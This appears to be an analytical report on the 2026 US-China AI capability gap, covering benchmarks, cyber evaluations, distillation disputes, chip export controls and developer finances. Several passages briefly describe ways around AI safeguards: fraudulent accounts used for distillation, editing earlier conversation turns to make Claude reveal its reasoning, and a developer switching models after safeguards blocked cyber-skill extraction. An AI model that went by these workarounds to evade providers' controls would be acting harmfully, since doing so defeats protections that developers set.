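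The gap on PortBench, a private test, remained large. Mythos Preview scored 80%, nearly twice as much as either Chinese model.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The announcement relied on benchmarks Moonshot had chosen, and many commentators concluded that China had caught up. Business Standard (2026) said Kimi K3 performed comparably to the most expensive American models, on a much lower budget. Two weeks later Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, which the publication said in the same article "appeared to match or exceed" Anthropic's Fable 5. These releases raised new doubts about whether American chip controls were working.

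A week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of Kimi K3's cyber capability that found it well below the newest American models. On ExploitBench, which measures how powerful an attack a model can build from each of 41 known flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can make the target run any program. The leading American models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

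Kimi K3 came closer on "The Last Ones", where it reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had completed it before, and the two most capable of those succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten.

Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model in the comparison and improved steadily on GLM-5.2, but it could not do the hardest part of a task that American models completed about half the time. These results show how much a favourable set of public benchmarks can leave out. The joint test covered only cyber tasks, so it doesn't refute Moonshot's claims about other kinds of work. Even within cyber, the overall estimate for Kimi K3 rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than those for other models.

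### GLM-5.3 and the cyber jump of April

GLM-5.3 was the first sign that a Chinese developer had matched the American advances of April. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, published the weights two weeks later. Z.ai said it needed the delay for safety evaluations and security work.

In Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 matches leading US models at finding flaws but is far behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 at exploiting them (eWeek, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). On CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, just above Mythos 5 (83.8%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Among the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench, only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

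GLM-5.3's 54% is close to the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, but the comparison is rough because Z.ai ran the test inside Claude Code, which has a richer set of tools than CAISI used. But in a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote that an unnamed American frontier developer had tested Z.ai's newest open-weight model in September and also found it comparable to Mythos Preview, in this case at building complete exploits on its own. The committee added that NIST considered the model the most cyber-capable open-weight release so far.

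If these reports are right, Z.ai matched the April jump in exploit development in about four months. The committee concluded that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in areas critical to national security, especially cyber. The evidence supports this for exploit development, but it doesn't show parity. By August the leading American model was Mythos 5, and GLM-5.3 trailed it by almost 24 points on Z.ai's own figures.

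Outside tests also showed progress in programming. On FrontierSWE, a benchmark of difficult software engineering projects, GLM-5.3 ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5, and GLM-5.2 ranked fifth, according to KrASIA. However, developers tune their models for well-known tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of the release, argues that Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because its scores directly affect its share price. The same article calls subtle tuning standard practice at many laboratories, so tuning would explain only part of any Chinese advantage on public tests.

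### The record low and the nine-month warning

Most reports of a record-low AI gap between the US and China use a percentage published by Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the news company. The figure was about 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 6% in June, a record low at the time according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. It fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to a China Daily report on 9 October that didn't explain how Bloomberg Intelligence calculates it. The record applies only within Bloomberg Intelligence's own series, since Stanford's figure for March was already lower.

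Seven weeks later, on 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). Nine months is the upper limit of what Ahmed thought might happen, and doesn't show that the lag had already grown.

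Both claims could be true, because percentage gaps stay small on tests that are easy for every strong model. For example, V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics while lagging eight months overall.

V4.1 Flash, the model that produced the record low, trailed US models by wide margins on harder tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, introduced a new version of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. In its test of autonomous scientific research, V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. In its test of real software engineering, V4.1 Flash was the best open-weight model, with 28%, but Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46%. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports these results. They are consistent with the view of Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology quoted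 in China Daily, that Chinese models are broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use.

### December 2026

American developers released several stronger models in November. When Chinese developers replied in early December, they made up little ground. These are some of the scores on the new Artificial Analysis index on 8 December, as Huxiu reported them:

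| Model | Developer | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | United States | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | United States | 62 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | United States | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | United States | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | United States | 54 |
| MiniMax-M4 | MiniMax | China | 47 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 47 |
| GLM-5.4 | Z.ai | China | 42 |

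Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places. MiniMax-M4, released on 3 December, was the highest-ranked Chinese model, in twelfth place. Sol, Sonnet and Hydrogen each scored higher than any Chinese model, though none of them is its developer's strongest model.

When Artificial Analysis introduced this version of the index in late October, the top American score was 58 and the top Chinese score was 46. Six weeks later the scores were 65 and 47, so the gap had grown from 12 points to 18. This is the best evidence that the gap has widened recently, because the tests were the same on both dates.

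Huxiu also contrasts the 18-point gap with a gap of only four points in January. That comparison is misleading, because the January figure comes from an older version of the index. In the new version, Artificial Analysis raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 45% to 60%, and gave 55% of the weight to four complex agentic tasks. Chinese models had already done worst on private and agentic tests, so some of the increase between January and December would have appeared even if nobody had released a new model. A model's standing can depend heavily on the tests used. In August, GLM-5.3 was close behind the American leaders in coding and some cyber tests, but it scored only 32 on the new index.

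Converting an 18-point gap into months requires knowing how quickly the leaders are improving. If American developers kept gaining seven points every six weeks, they would cover 18 points in about three and a half months, a short lag by past standards. At half that speed it would take seven months, the same as Epoch AI's average lag for 2023 to 2025. The November gains came from a cluster of launches and probably overstate the long-run rate, so the larger score gap doesn't by itself show that China is further behind in time than before.

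### Gaps between developers in the same country

In spring 2026, the gap between the top American and Chinese developers was much larger than the gaps among the leading developers within each country. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI led with 159.4 points, followed by Google with 156.6, Anthropic with 156.2 and Meta with 155.1. Moonshot led in China with 151.6, followed by Alibaba with 150.2 and Z.ai with 149.9. OpenAI was almost eight points ahead of Moonshot, while the top three American developers were within about three points of each other and the three Chinese developers within two. Meta, fourth among the American developers, was 3.5 points ahead of Moonshot.

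The lags were short as well. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, released in April, was about level with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released two months earlier. Meta's Muse Spark, also from April, was about level with an Anthropic model from February. In China, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot each released a model within three weeks, each scoring higher than the one before. If one of these companies had stopped training new models, its country's best model would have been only slightly worse for at least the next few months.

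In December, Anthropic led OpenAI by three points on the Artificial Analysis index, MiniMax and Moonshot were tied, and Z.ai was five points behind them. The order within China changes often. In January Moonshot had the highest-ranked Chinese model and DeepSeek was in the world's top ten, but by December MiniMax had the top Chinese model and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was outside the top twenty. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American frontier developers with a changing group of dozens in China. Having many developers protects China against the failure of any one company, but it has not so far kept a Chinese model at the top of the world rankings.

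### Which claims of narrowing or widening hold up

The table lists the lags by date. Some are between China and the United States and others are between open-weight and closed models, but the two kinds largely overlap.

| Period or model | Source | Domain | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | General | China and US | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| January to September 2025 | UK AISI | Cyber | Open and closed | 6 to 10 |
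| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | CAISI | Agentic software and cyber | China and US | More than 5 |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | Open and closed | 4 on average |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | Epoch AI's scores | General | China and US | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | General | China and US | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Open and closed | 5 |
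| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | UK AISI | Long cyberattacks | Open and closed | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | General | China and US | 6 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | Cyber | China and US | 4 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Open and closed | 4 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | UK AISI | Long cyberattacks | Open and closed | Almost 7 |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | US developer, cited by the House Homeland Security Committee | Exploit development | China and US | About 4 |

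The claim that the gap is narrowing is strongest for cyber capabilities. UK AISI and CAISI independently found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind, and GLM-5.3 seems to have stayed about that close even after the American advances of April. Only the older baseline used to measure the narrowing is hard to check. The claim is weaker for long cyberattacks, where the best open-weight model was still almost seven months behind in June.

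The evidence shows no clear trend in the general capability gap. Estimates for 2026 range from four to eight months, all within the range that Epoch AI recorded for 2023 to 2025. Most of the variation comes from the choice of tests. Epoch AI's four-month average for open-weight models would be six months under the stricter rule for ties. The fall in Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage from 15 to 3 may be accurate for whatever it measures, but the new Artificial Analysis tests show that it doesn't describe the gap in general capability between the two countries' models.

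The gap in scores has widened since October, but the evidence covers only six weeks and one index. Whether the lag in time also grows depends on when a Chinese model reaches the 65 points scored by Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November. The lag averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025, so a Chinese model that reached 65 points by June 2027 would be no further behind than that average.

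## Why do followers catch up, and what keeps them behind?

Chinese developers have mostly stayed four to eight months behind the American frontier, although they have far less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three ways for a company to make up for a shortage of chips: invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or learn from the leaders' models. A company can also wait, because the compute needed for a fixed capability falls every year. Epoch AI judges each method by whether it helps followers more than leaders. If a new algorithm doubles what every company gets from a chip, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute still has only a tenth of the leader's effective compute.

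### How large the compute gap is

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by even more. The United States accounts for 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 and China for 10%, a somewhat smaller gap of about seven to one. Estimates for individual models are rougher. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and that training OpenAI's o1, an earlier reasoning model, took 4 × 10^25, but it calls the o1 figure speculative.

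Developers use most of their compute for experiments rather than the final training run. They train many trial models to learn which changes help and whether the gains hold in larger models. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A chip shortage therefore limits how many ideas a follower can test, as well as how large a model it can train and how many customers it can serve.

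### Inventing better methods

A shortage of chips gives a company a strong reason to use them efficiently. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model stores about earlier text, reducing the memory needed to run it. It also introduced group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. The method scores each of a model's several answers to the same problem against the group's average, so the developer doesn't need a second model to estimate how good an answer should be. Epoch AI adds that followers can try riskier ideas because a failed training run costs them less than it would a leader.

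Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November 2026. The model has 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). However, it scored five points below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index.

Epoch AI doubts that followers invent faster than leaders overall. Leaders can run more experiments, and some inventions, such as the Transformer design behind most modern language models, save more compute in larger training runs. Leaders also pay better. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a roughly twofold difference after adjusting for the cost of living.

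OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, produced Transformer-based language models, reasoning models and scaling laws (formulas that predict how performance improves with compute). Compute may not have led to these inventions, since successful inventors also attract money for chips, but this record gives no reason to expect followers to out-invent leaders. That matters because invention is the only one of these methods that could put a follower ahead, while the others mainly help it reach a level the leader has already reached.

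### Copying the leaders' methods

Followers learn methods from published papers, conversations between researchers, hiring, and guesswork based on public clues. Four months after OpenAI presented o1, DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities and cost about 4% as much to access, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. Several other developers also followed o1 within months. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, with little public information. Just knowing that something is possible helps, because a follower can commit fully to an approach it might otherwise have considered too risky.

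But copying takes time. Epoch AI points out that even a company that learned a leader's whole recipe on release day would still have to train a model, which might take three months, while the leader kept improving. The follower also has to work out which details matter. MiniMax and Z.ai spend heavily on experiments, which suggests that copying doesn't make this work unnecessary.

Leaders also copy followers. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a detailed account of its training, and Rhodium Group predicted in early 2025 that developers outside China would use DeepSeek's techniques to build more powerful models rather than to cut their compute budgets. Leading Chinese developers publish most of their weights, while the top American ones mostly don't, so in this respect leaders can copy followers more easily than followers can copy leaders. Researchers also move in both directions. Copying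 helps explain why OpenAI's head start in reasoning models lasted months instead of years, but it does little to narrow the difference in compute.

### Waiting for compute to go further

By Woodward and Rogoyski's figure, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in about 27 months, or a little over three halvings. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could therefore reach the leader's present level in that time without buying more chips, provided it learned the new algorithms.

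Falling costs make it hard to keep any fixed level of capability exclusive for long, but they don't shrink the gap between followers and leaders, because leaders use the same savings to train better models. Followers have kept up far better than a 27-month wait would imply, so they must also be gaining from more chips, copied methods or distillation.

### What distillation can transfer

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many requests and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because a leader has no stronger rival to learn from.

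DeepSeek's R1 has been the teacher in one of the best-known examples, in which Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models were the students. Epoch AI gives these scores on AIME (competition mathematics), MATH (an easier set of competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
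| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student model distilled from R1 scored less than five points below it on MATH, but 22 points below on GPQA Diamond and 24 below on AIME. A developer that reported only the MATH results would make distillation appear to lose almost no performance. On GPQA Diamond, the smallest student scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

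The extra training takes little compute. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through that data with the 32-billion-parameter model would take about 8 × 10^20 operations. That is roughly a five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1, though it leaves out the compute used to pretrain Qwen and generate the answers.

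Distillation saves less compute across a broad range of abilities than it does on some individual benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that it cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA Diamond and by orders of magnitude on MATH. Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so Epoch AI concludes that it accounted for at most a sixfold saving in that case. Overall, Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it. Distilled models may also do worse outside the benchmarks their developers had in mind, especially on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

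### The dispute over Chinese distillation

American companies prohibit rivals from using their models in this way. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were harvesting its models' outputs, according to the law and policy site Just Security. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, extended the accusations to seven Chinese developers. An exchange is one request and its answer, and the counts are minimums:

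| Company | February report | September report | Period of September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
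| SenseTime | – | No count | – |

Even the February figures are large compared with what distillation requires. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have yielded 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as a developer needs to distil R1.

The accused companies and the Chinese government have said little in detail. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not commented publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations. China's commerce ministry later said the American claims had no basis in fact or law, according to the Chinese business magazine Caixin (*Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练*, 2026). China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

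The evidence that distillation took place is fairly strong. Anthropic says it traced accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. However, Anthropic competes with these companies and favours export controls on China, and outsiders can't check its counts of exchanges. The counts also cover different periods and uses, so we can't use them to rank the companies by how much they learned. Most of Z.ai's exchanges, for example, were for cleaning up text it had already collected.

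It is harder to establish how much Chinese models owe to distillation. In a joint advisory in September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' AI development, not a supplement to it. Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with release dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions, but that wouldn't explain R1's original success. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the think tank SCSP (2026), is more cautious. It acknowledges that Chinese engineers made real advances and says benchmark scores can't separate those advances from gains due to distillation.

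Two results in cyber tests fit the accusations. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests Kimi K3 did badly at building exploits because Moonshot had trained it on Claude's answers, few of which would have covered advanced attacks because Anthropic's filters block such requests. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did much better on ExploitBench a month later. Anthropic says Z.ai had tried to distil Fable's cyber skills, given up because of the safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. The contrast is suggestive, but Z.ai may simply have put more work into cyber tasks than Moonshot did.

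### Why distillation doesn't replace reinforcement learning

A distilled model learns to write what its teacher would write. On a long task, it will eventually make a mistake that the teacher didn't make, and the teacher's transcripts may not show how to recover. Reinforcement learning addresses this by having the model attempt the task itself many times. It can also keep improving a model as long as the developer can tell better results from worse ones, while imitation offers no obvious way to surpass the teacher.

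For this kind of training, the developer has to build environments where the model can practise, such as a software project with automatic tests, and needs enough chips to run a very large number of attempts. A collection of good answers is therefore not enough. Epoch AI, citing Nathan Lambert, concludes that followers will probably still have to do this training themselves if they want models that reason well across many kinds of task.

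Anthropic's accusations support this conclusion. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training environments, and that distillers use Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. These companies would have had little reason to do any of this if copied answers were enough. A leader's model can make a follower's reinforcement learning cheaper, but the follower still has to supply the chips.

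### Attempts to stop distillation

During 2026 Anthropic strengthened its distillation-detection software, began requiring some users to prove their identity, and had Claude summarise its reasoning so that transcripts would be less useful for training. With Fable 5.1 it also stopped new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common trick for getting Claude to reveal its full reasoning. The NSA, CISA and FBI advised AI companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers would also harm any legitimate customer a company wrongly suspected. The government itself had done less by mid-October. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), it had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation.

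The defences seem to be having some effect. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. The Business Times reported that one person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. But one company's safeguards achieve little if a rival with a similar model is easier to distil. After OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Followers can also buy records of other people's conversations with American models, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, and these purchases are harder to block than direct requests.

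Leaders can also withhold their best models, so that followers have to learn from weaker ones. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and says it has seen no attempts to distil them. But withholding Mythos Preview did not protect its lead for long, since Z.ai reportedly came close to it in exploit development after about four months.

### Export controls and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It barred Nvidia's H100 in the first round and the H800, a slower version made for the Chinese market, a year later. According to Rhodium Group, DeepSeek called limited access to chips a significant obstacle, but the company still assembled enough to train V3 and R1. American officials expected the controls to matter more as newer Nvidia chips spread outside China.

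Chinese companies partly got around US export controls by smuggling American chips and renting them in other countries' data centres. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that overseas Nvidia chips were decisive in the development of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of having access to Nvidia's export-controlled GB300 chips. If these claims are right, Kimi K3 is evidence of gaps in the controls, but it doesn't show that Chinese developers can get as close to the frontier without American hardware.

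On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict overseas rentals of American chips. The new rule requires foreign data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Suppliers need a licence to ship American chips to a data centre that provides such companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s or 330 newer B200s, KIberblick reports. That is fewer chips than the South Korean consortium used for A.X K1, and less than 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster.

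According to anonymous insiders, the rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later, and Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas compute. With a year between releases, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, so Moonshot's average lag would grow by about three months even if every new model came as close to the frontier as before. Moonshot's prediction assumes a complete loss of access, but the rule requires licences and isn't an outright ban.

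Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. The argument is more convincing for reinforcement learning than for distillation itself, since training on a few billion tokens takes very little compute. Chip controls limit what a follower can do with a leader's answers more than they limit its ability to collect them.

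As of April, Epoch AI guessed that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers had not changed much, which would explain why the capability gap had not either. It thought the capability gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of export controls and because China's own chip production is hard to expand quickly.

### From compute to months

A simple formula shows how a compute gap translates into a lag. Suppose the leader's effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms and data, grows g-fold a year, and the follower always has 1/k as much. The follower has today what the leader had L years ago, when the leader's effective compute was smaller by a factor of g^L. So g^L = k, and therefore

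L = ln k / ln g.

If the leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year (g = 12), a follower with a tenth as much (k = 10) is about 11 months behind. If distillation makes up a factor of three, k falls to 3.3 and the lag to about 6 months.

The value of 12 is an assumption. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures imply that spending on a frontier training run grows about 3.5-fold a year and that algorithms become about 2.8 times as efficient. Together these give a factor of nearly 10. A yearly fall of about 18% in the price of compute would raise it to 12. The table shows how the lag, in months, changes with other assumptions:

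| Follower's effective compute | g = 5 | g = 12 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/10 of the leader's | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 1/10 of the leader's | 17 | 11 | 9 |
| 1/20 of the leader's | 22 | 14 | 12 |

When g is 12, doubling the compute gap adds only about three months to the lag, whatever the gap was before. Export controls would therefore have to cut a follower's compute drastically to put it years behind. The lag stays the same if the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's, but increases if it grows more slowly. If the leader's effective compute grew twelvefold a year and the follower's eightfold, the follower would fall another two months behind each year.

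The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the disadvantage from the lag. With g at 12, lags of four to eight months correspond to an effective disadvantage of 2.3 to 5.2 times. If leaders have ten times as much raw compute, followers are making up a factor of roughly two to four by other means. That is consistent with Epoch AI's guess about distillation, but better algorithms or a greater focus on a few training runs could produce the same result.

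All these numbers are illustrative because the formula is simplified. It treats capability as a single quantity that depends only on effective compute, but distillation saves far more on some tasks than on others. The tenfold spending figure includes experiments and serving customers, so the gap between individual training runs may be larger or smaller. The formula also omits the time a follower needs to notice a new method, collect data and train a model, and it can't predict breakthroughs such as reasoning models. Finally, it assumes that the leader's rate of progress doesn't depend on its lead, which may stop being true as AI speeds up AI research.

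## Can leading developers keep paying for the frontier when cheaper rivals are close behind?

A developer with a lead of four to eight months has little time to earn back the cost of a model before rivals offer something similar for less. In 2026 Anthropic's revenue roughly covered its running costs, while OpenAI expected to spend more than twice what it earned. China's leading developers together earned about a tenth as much as those two companies. China's specialist AI companies raised far more from investors than they earned from customers.

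### What a place at the frontier costs

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Training costs have risen more slowly, about 3.5-fold a year, partly because each dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance every year.

The estimated cost of individual training runs has grown more slowly. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, puts the most expensive run to date in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. That means the cost has roughly doubled each year, which is at the bottom of Woodward and Rogoyski's range of two to three and a half times a year. These estimates cover only energy and the share of the chips' working life used by the final run, not experiments, staff or the cost of serving customers.

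A developer's total compute bill is far larger. Anthropic's was almost $10 billion, including infrastructure, in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Revenue covers part of this growth, because developers need more chips as they gain customers.

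A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to run. Construction takes about two years, so whoever funds one must commit the money long before knowing which developer will be ahead when it opens. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected AI investment for the year at nearly $700 billion. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* projects that China's companies will invest about $139 billion in 2026 and $193 billion in 2027, and puts China's buildout at 15 to 20% of the American level.

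### Revenue, losses and funding

The table gives annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) and gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service). Most figures are Rhodium Group estimates from summer 2026, reported in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) and 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

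| Developer | Country | Annualised revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | $65 billion | 65% |
| OpenAI | United States | $40 billion | – |
| ByteDance | China | $4 billion | – |
| Alibaba | China | $2.4 billion | – |
| Z.ai | China | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Moonshot AI | China | $1 billion | – |
| MiniMax | China | $0.8 billion | 18% |
| DeepSeek | China | $0.5 billion | 45% |

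Epoch AI puts DeepSeek's revenue at about $1 billion, according to *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, an article by 张 on a Chinese financial news site. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of model access and leave out much of what the companies earn from AI elsewhere.

Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026 on revenue of $33.2 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). But Tully (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that most of the $80 billion lost in the first half came from revaluing notes that investors could convert into shares. The notes gained value as Anthropic did, and accounting rules treat that gain as a loss for the company even though no cash leaves it. Without that charge and several others, including pay in shares, Anthropic made an operating profit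 of $1.6 billion in the half-year. Its operations also brought in $3.9 billion in cash.

OpenAI's losses are mostly real spending. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.1 billion in 2025, but it still lost $21 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) used audited accounts and reported a larger net loss of about $38.5 billion, which must include items beyond the $34 billion of spending. For 2026, OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion and a cash burn of $45 billion, about 80% more than it had forecast, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). It expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, even if revenue triples to $105 billion.

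Investors have treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently. When Anthropic filed to go public, it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The offering in November raised a record $81.3 billion. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, according to Global Neighbours' *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever*. By December, however, it was struggling to complete a $20 billion round, and borrowing was expensive because it had no credit rating from the major agencies.

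### The case that a short lead can't pay for itself

Suppose a company spends billions on a new model, and within months a rival matches it and sells its own far more cheaply, or publishes the weights so that anyone can offer it cheaply. The leader has to cut its prices or lose customers, and it can't earn enough to fund the next, more expensive model. Woodward and Rogoyski trace a version of this worry to an internal Google memo, leaked in 2023, which said that AI laboratories had "no moat", meaning nothing to stop a competitor from overtaking them.

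Publishing a model's weights can quickly push down its price. On 26 August 2026, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash and put the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. A day later, twelve other companies were selling access to it. By 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. Total use of the model had grown by 17%, but Z.ai's share had fallen from 88% to 22%, so it handled about 70% less traffic than at the start. 张 also reports an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

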